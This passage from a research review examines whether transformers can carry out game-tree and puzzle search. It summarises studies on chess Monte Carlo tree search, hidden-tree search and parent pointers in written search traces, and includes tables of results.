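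Some evidence supports the explanation based on threats. Of the fitted settings, only *C* predicted how often a model won, and models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats did better. If the cause is poor tracking of the tree or unreliable predictions, a model that learns to write accurate positions and back up their values should be able to use deeper search.

### Training on written game trees

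Schultz and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on game records to list the legal moves in a position, estimate each one's chance of winning, and write the position that follows. In chess, it updated the position correctly in at least 99.6% of cases, even on random boards unlike those in real games, so a transformer can learn to predict later positions reliably.

They used the model for search in two ways. In one, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model for moves, values and new positions. The program combines the values and picks the move, so deeper positions affect the choice by design. More search made the model stronger at chess:

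| Simulations per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

The ratings are approximate because they rely on Stockfish's ratings in fast games, and the searching model is too slow to play those. In Connect Four, search added at least 244 points.

In the other method, the model writes the whole search itself. Schultz and colleagues trained a model to write out a minimax tree as text, with values from Stockfish, and then give the best move. The prompt sets the depth of the tree and the number of moves to consider at each position. On 5,980 positions, the model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and it played better when the prompt asked for a larger tree.

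In one position, the model first rated a move to d6 highest. After extending its three best candidates by one step, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. This switch would be expected if the written replies influence the choice. Training did reward the model for choosing the move that came out best in the tree.

But a larger tree also means more tokens and so more forward passes, which could help even if the model made little use of the values in the text. Schultz and colleagues don't report changing those values to see whether the final move changes accordingly. If it did, the myopia in four-in-a-row would look like a product of how general language models learn to reason, not a limit of the transformer.

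### Searching a tree the prompt does not contain

A model can't recalculate missing text from the prompt if the prompt never contained the tree. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied search under this condition, as Yang and colleagues did with their hidden trees. The model tries to find the leaf with the highest reward in a limited number of steps. At each step it picks a node it has not visited, then learns which nodes lie below that node and gets a noisy estimate of the average reward at the leaves beneath.

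Kim and colleagues prove that a three-layer transformer can carry out a greedy version of this search exactly. Suppose the model has visited node *a*, which has value 0.2 and successors *c* and *d*, and node *b*, which has value 0.6 and successors *e* and *f*. The first layer marks the visited nodes. The second finds the unvisited ones and gives each its parent's value, so *c* and *d* get 0.2 while *e* and *f* get 0.6. The third picks an unvisited node with the highest value, *e* or *f*.

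Twelve layers are enough for a form of Monte Carlo tree search that also favours less-visited branches, provided the model writes out its path from the root at each step. Longer searches need larger vectors but no extra layers. With 50 steps and two successors per node, the three-layer network needs vectors of 110 numbers and the twelve-layer one needs 726. The proofs use an idealised form of attention and allow any function in place of the feed-forward part.

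Kim and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers to imitate several search methods, using records of 20,000 searches for training and validation. On new trees, the networks found rewards about as well as the methods they had imitated. But only the networks imitating simpler methods, which choose directly among all unvisited nodes, came close to the original probabilities for each next step. For methods that work down from the root, the probabilities differed much more. Kim and colleagues point out that the training records left out the path from the root, so the network had to work it out in a single step. They also suggest that some differences in the order of visits have little effect on the outcome. Similar results therefore don't show that a network has learned the same search.

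Existing language models did poorly. Qwen3-8B did about as well as picking unvisited nodes at random, and worse with its reasoning switched on. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned it on a different task, finding a route from one academic paper to another through linked papers. The training examples came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash guided by an external search program. The table shows how often each version reached the target:

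| Model | Chooses the next paper itself | External program chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 50.0% | 54.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved the model's ability to search, but better scoring of the paths could account for most of the gain in both columns. In the right-hand column, the same program chose the next paper before and after fine-tuning, and the model only proposed papers and scored the paths. Success still rose from 28.6% to 54.8%, a larger gain than in the other column. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 42 problems, in which case the fine-tuned model's two results differ by two successes.

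Hidden trees would suit the editing experiment well because the model would have no source for the rewards other than the record. If an experimenter changed a recorded reward and the model did not respond, that would mean it had not used the record.

### Marking where the search resumes

Ordinary reasoning text often leaves unclear which earlier position a model is going back to, as when it writes "let me try something else". In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) tested whether this matters by training a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write searches for three kinds of puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks, crossing a grid with obstacles, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. One version wrote each action and the resulting position. The other also numbered the positions and gave the number of the one it was continuing from, which Kang and colleagues call a parent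 pointer.

Both versions first learned from the same searches. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for correct solutions and penalised long searches. Afterwards, the version with pointers solved more puzzles and examined fewer positions in all three tasks.

Some failures occurred after the search had succeeded. The model had visited all the positions needed for a solution but then wrote a wrong final plan. Multiplying each failure rate by the share of failures of this kind gives the last two columns:

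| Task | Solved, no pointers | Solved, pointers | Solution found but not used, no pointers | Solution found but not used, pointers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 97.3% | 100% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Grid | 94.9% | 100% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Sokoban | 85.9% | 89.6% | 10.1% | 4.7% |

In Sokoban, pointers more than halved these failures, while failures of the search itself rose slightly, from 4.0% to 5.7%. The improvement seems to come from the model using its search better, not from finding more solutions. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, though, because without pointers, Kang and colleagues counted a solution as found if the visited positions could form a complete path, even if the model never connected them.

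Mistakes about the positions also hurt performance. When Kang and colleagues blocked impossible moves in Sokoban, the version with pointers improved from 89.6% to 98.9%, close to the 99.1% of an external search program that used the same language model to score moves and always had the correct next position. They could not do this for the version without pointers, because checking a move requires knowing where it starts.

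These results fit the suggestion that models fail to use written search partly because they lose track of the tree and partly because the positions they write are unreliable. But the puzzles have a fixed goal and no opponent, so the model only has to recover a path it has already found. In four-in-a-row, it would also have to carry the value of the opponent's best reply back to the first move. Kang and colleagues did not test whether pointers help with that.
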